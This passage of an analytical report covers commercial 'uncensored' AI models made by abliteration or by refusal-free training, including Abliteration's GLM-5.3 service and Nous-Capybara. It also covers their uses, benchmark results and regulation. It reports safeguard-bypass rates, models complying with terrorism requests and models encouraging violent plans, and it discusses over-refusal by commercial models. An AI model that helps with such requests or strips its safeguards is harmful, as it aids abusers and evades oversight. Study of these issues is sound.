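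The company also seeks government customers. Its page *Customer-Controlled AI Access for Authorized Government Missions* promises not to substitute "a private vendor's content policy" for an agency's legal authority, and offers a fixed version of the model that won't change unexpectedly. These terms are close to what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. An agency that accepted them for the GLM version would be relying on a Chinese laboratory for the underlying model. The page doesn't show that any agency has bought the service.

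### The critics of Abliteration

Abliteration's co-founder, Devon, says defenders need to model bad actors in order to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*. This is a good reason to give defenders a permissive model, but a weaker reason to give one to people nobody has vetted.

Gizmodo called the approach reckless. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called it a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in altered models. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, found it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous abilities without any regulation.

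The company could reply with the substitution argument, since other people also offer GLM-5.3 without refusals. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router*, a service that passes requests to whichever host is available, lists several. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a much larger service of the same kind. The argument holds for any one seller, but the sellers together have made a difference, because few people own a computer that can run a model as large as GLM-5.3, and a hosted copy lets them use it without one.

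On 23 October, Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that Abliteration had released a cheaper model. That week, website owners were hurrying to fix two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. A model that doesn't refuse could help both people fixing such flaws and people exploiting them. The timing was embarrassing, but it isn't evidence that anyone used the new model in an attack.

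### Nous Research and training without refusals

Nous Research, another American company, trains its own low-refusal models instead of removing refusals from a finished assistant. Lin and colleagues describe an early example, Nous-Capybara, which was built on a base model from the French company Mistral. It was trained on three collections of text from which refusals and similar material had been removed, so it learned to act as an assistant while seeing few examples of one refusing.

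This takes more work than abliteration but gives the maker more control, including over the assistant's tone and habits. The resulting model may still refuse, since an assistant can pick up the habit without being trained to refuse. Lin and colleagues call Nous-Capybara only "likely" to be uncensored, a judgement based on its ancestry.

One of the three collections, Capybara, was also the dataset that uncensored models in the study used most often, with 87 of them listing it. A company that publishes such data can therefore influence many models that don't carry its name.

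The two companies also take different risks with their reputations. When Abliteration's product misbehaves, people may blame Abliteration, Z.ai or both. Mistral supplied only a base model with no refusals to remove, so Nous Research would find it harder to share the blame with Mistral for how its assistant behaves.

### What people use them for

The best evidence of use comes from Lin and colleagues, who looked for online services built on the uncensored models they had identified. They found 52, some of which did more than one thing:

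- erotic role-play: 37
- uncensored chat: 15
- hacking help and malicious code: 10
- erotic stories: 8

The study classifies erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious, along with hacking. This category is too broad, because erotica about fictional adults is legal in many countries and is similar to what OpenAI planned to offer in its adult mode. By these figures, most of the commercial demand is for sexual content rather than help with crime.

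Some uses of uncensored copies are abusive. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and, according to reports the study cites, offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The service banned these scenarios and began to remove them, but users disguised new ones. The 10 hacking services are harder to judge because their customers could include both professional security testers and criminals.

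Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 posts on three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Most advertised services, while others taught readers to set up their own. The researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed sellers who concealed what they were using. Of 229 free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, they judged only 14 to have malicious purposes. Most of the 229 were harmless tools that people run on their own computers.

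Uncensored copies also have legitimate uses in policing and security. NPR quotes Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, an American counter-terrorism research centre, as saying that police might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions security research and catching bad actors. But many defenders don't need an uncensored copy. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recommends that companies host an open model themselves, and the one Hugging Face used in July was unaltered.

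### What the models say and what harm follows

A model that answers a criminal's request may not help the criminal, who may already know the answer or never act on it. The answer may also be wrong.

In its 2026 pilot, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. About a third of the answers gave uplift, meaning help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. Two of the models were uncensored copies, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

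The ordinary models in the pilot did fairly badly, which makes the copies look less exceptional. Changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, so someone could get some of the same help from an ordinary model by lying about their purpose. The pilot used questions with no follow-up and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list, so it probably understates what a patient user could get.

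The benchmark's makers also keep a list of more than 30 real plots and attacks, connected with more than 70 deaths, in which someone used AI for practical help. The list covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many of these people used an uncensored copy. It also doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

The evidence about uncensored copies in particular is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. None of these accounts describes a completed attack or fraud.

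The lack of any death traced to these copies is weak evidence that they are harmless, because a model on someone's own computer leaves no record with a developer. Investigators might learn about it only if they seized the machine. It's reasonable to worry about these models already, but their compliance rates don't measure any damage they do.

Hunter worries more about encouragement than about information. A web search may turn up the same facts, but some abliterated models also respond to a violent plan with enthusiasm, which could matter a great deal to someone with nobody else to talk to. This enthusiasm fits the finding that models trained not to refuse often become less willing to challenge a user.

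### Why the original developer gets the blame and no money

Uncensored copies satisfy some of the demand for models that don't refuse, without the original developer having to sell one. Sokhansanj found 4,386 altered versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Meta didn't have to write their descriptions, answer their users' complaints or put its name on them. It may have gained a little from them, since tools built for a Llama copy can also work with the original.

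The developer usually earns nothing when someone else sells a copy. Z.ai sells access to its own models, so it may lose customers to Abliteration's version. An official version without refusals might win some of them back, but it would have to compete with free copies. It would also bring the risks to reputation that kept OpenAI from publishing a version of gpt-oss that does not refuse.

The developer may also be blamed, as Z.ai was. The company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was a first for a Chinese laboratory. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

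Six weeks later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because nobody can download Claude and switch its safeguards off.

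The two accounts are compatible. Downloaded weights don't include screening or monitoring, so the only safeguard left is the model's trained refusals, which can be present and still be easy to get around.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) argues that fears about open weights are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. These motives are a reason to want independent tests, but not to dismiss the results. CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The headline of *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) suggests why Anthropic was concerned, since an open-weight model was approaching the performance of one that Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

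Anthropic's complaint was about the ordinary GLM-5.3. Stronger refusals would have addressed much of it, even though Abliteration could probably have removed them too. Developers of open models therefore still benefit from training refusals well, because critics will test the version released under the developer's name.

For a company that keeps its weights private, the copies are mainly competitors. Each unnecessary refusal by Claude gives a customer another reason to try one. If the customer switches, Anthropic loses both the revenue and the chance to monitor what the customer does. This strengthens the case for giving verified professionals a permissive model. It is unclear how much business has moved to these copies because of refusals.

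### Licences and hosting rules

A developer can forbid some uses of an open model in its licence. Developers often list unsuitable uses in a model card, the description published with a model. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a model card is not an enforceable contract, and that an acceptable use policy that forms part of the licence has more legal force.

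Licences do not always stop people from using uncensored models commercially. Of the 98 uncensored models behind the 52 services that Lin and colleagues studied, 25 had licences that restricted commercial use, and 25 of the services were using such models commercially. To enforce a licence, a developer first has to find out which model a service runs, and the researchers sometimes had to examine network traffic to do this. Many uploaders are also anonymous. If the original licence allows anyone to alter and sell the model, doing so does not breach it.

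Hosting sites are in a better position to act because they can remove a file without going to court. According to Lin and colleagues, uncensored models violated Hugging Face's content policy in 2025, but the site acted only when users reported them. Five accounts were responsible for most downloads, so Hugging Face could disrupt the supply quickly. The disruption might not last, because a third of the uncensored models in the study had already spread to other sites. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms took abliterated models down.

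Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He also fears that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". Davidson and colleagues raised a similar worry about leaders with sole use of a very capable model. But today's uncensored copies are weaker than the best private models, so they do little to balance that power.

The law firm Akerman warns organisations that their own staff, as well as outsiders, could remove the refusals from an open model used internally. An employer that relies on a model's refusals should therefore restrict access to the weights or put a separate filter in front of the model.

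### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Some of these duties are lighter for open models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who alters another company's model generally takes on such duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

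Removing refusals takes so little computing that almost none of the uncensored copies would come near the threshold, which is based on the computing used to alter a model and not on how much its behaviour changed. The heavier duties fall on the developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce serious risks. They probably cannot do that honestly without considering what third parties will make from the weights.

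Europe's ban on nudification is better suited to altered models because it depends on a system's safeguards rather than how much work it took to remove them. But it doesn't cover most of what a text model might produce.

In the United States, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in August 2026, under which the largest developers give the government new models for a safety check before release. Gizmodo reported in September that the details of the check were not public and that all open-source models were exempt. No other federal policy required developers to include particular safeguards. At a White House summit later that month, technology executives signed a document agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". President Trump reportedly called the document "morally binding", which suggests that it isn't legally binding.

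The government can still test open models despite the exemption, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. But CAISI published that assessment on 17 September, after Z.ai had released the model, so a bad result could serve only as a warning.

Ending the exemption would not bring Abliteration under the framework either, because the framework covers new models from the biggest developers, and Abliteration is a small company that altered an existing model. A law aimed at companies that host altered models could require them to check customers or keep records, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their security models. Such a law would do little about models people run on their own laptops, but it could make the largest uncensored models harder to use, because most people need a host to run them.
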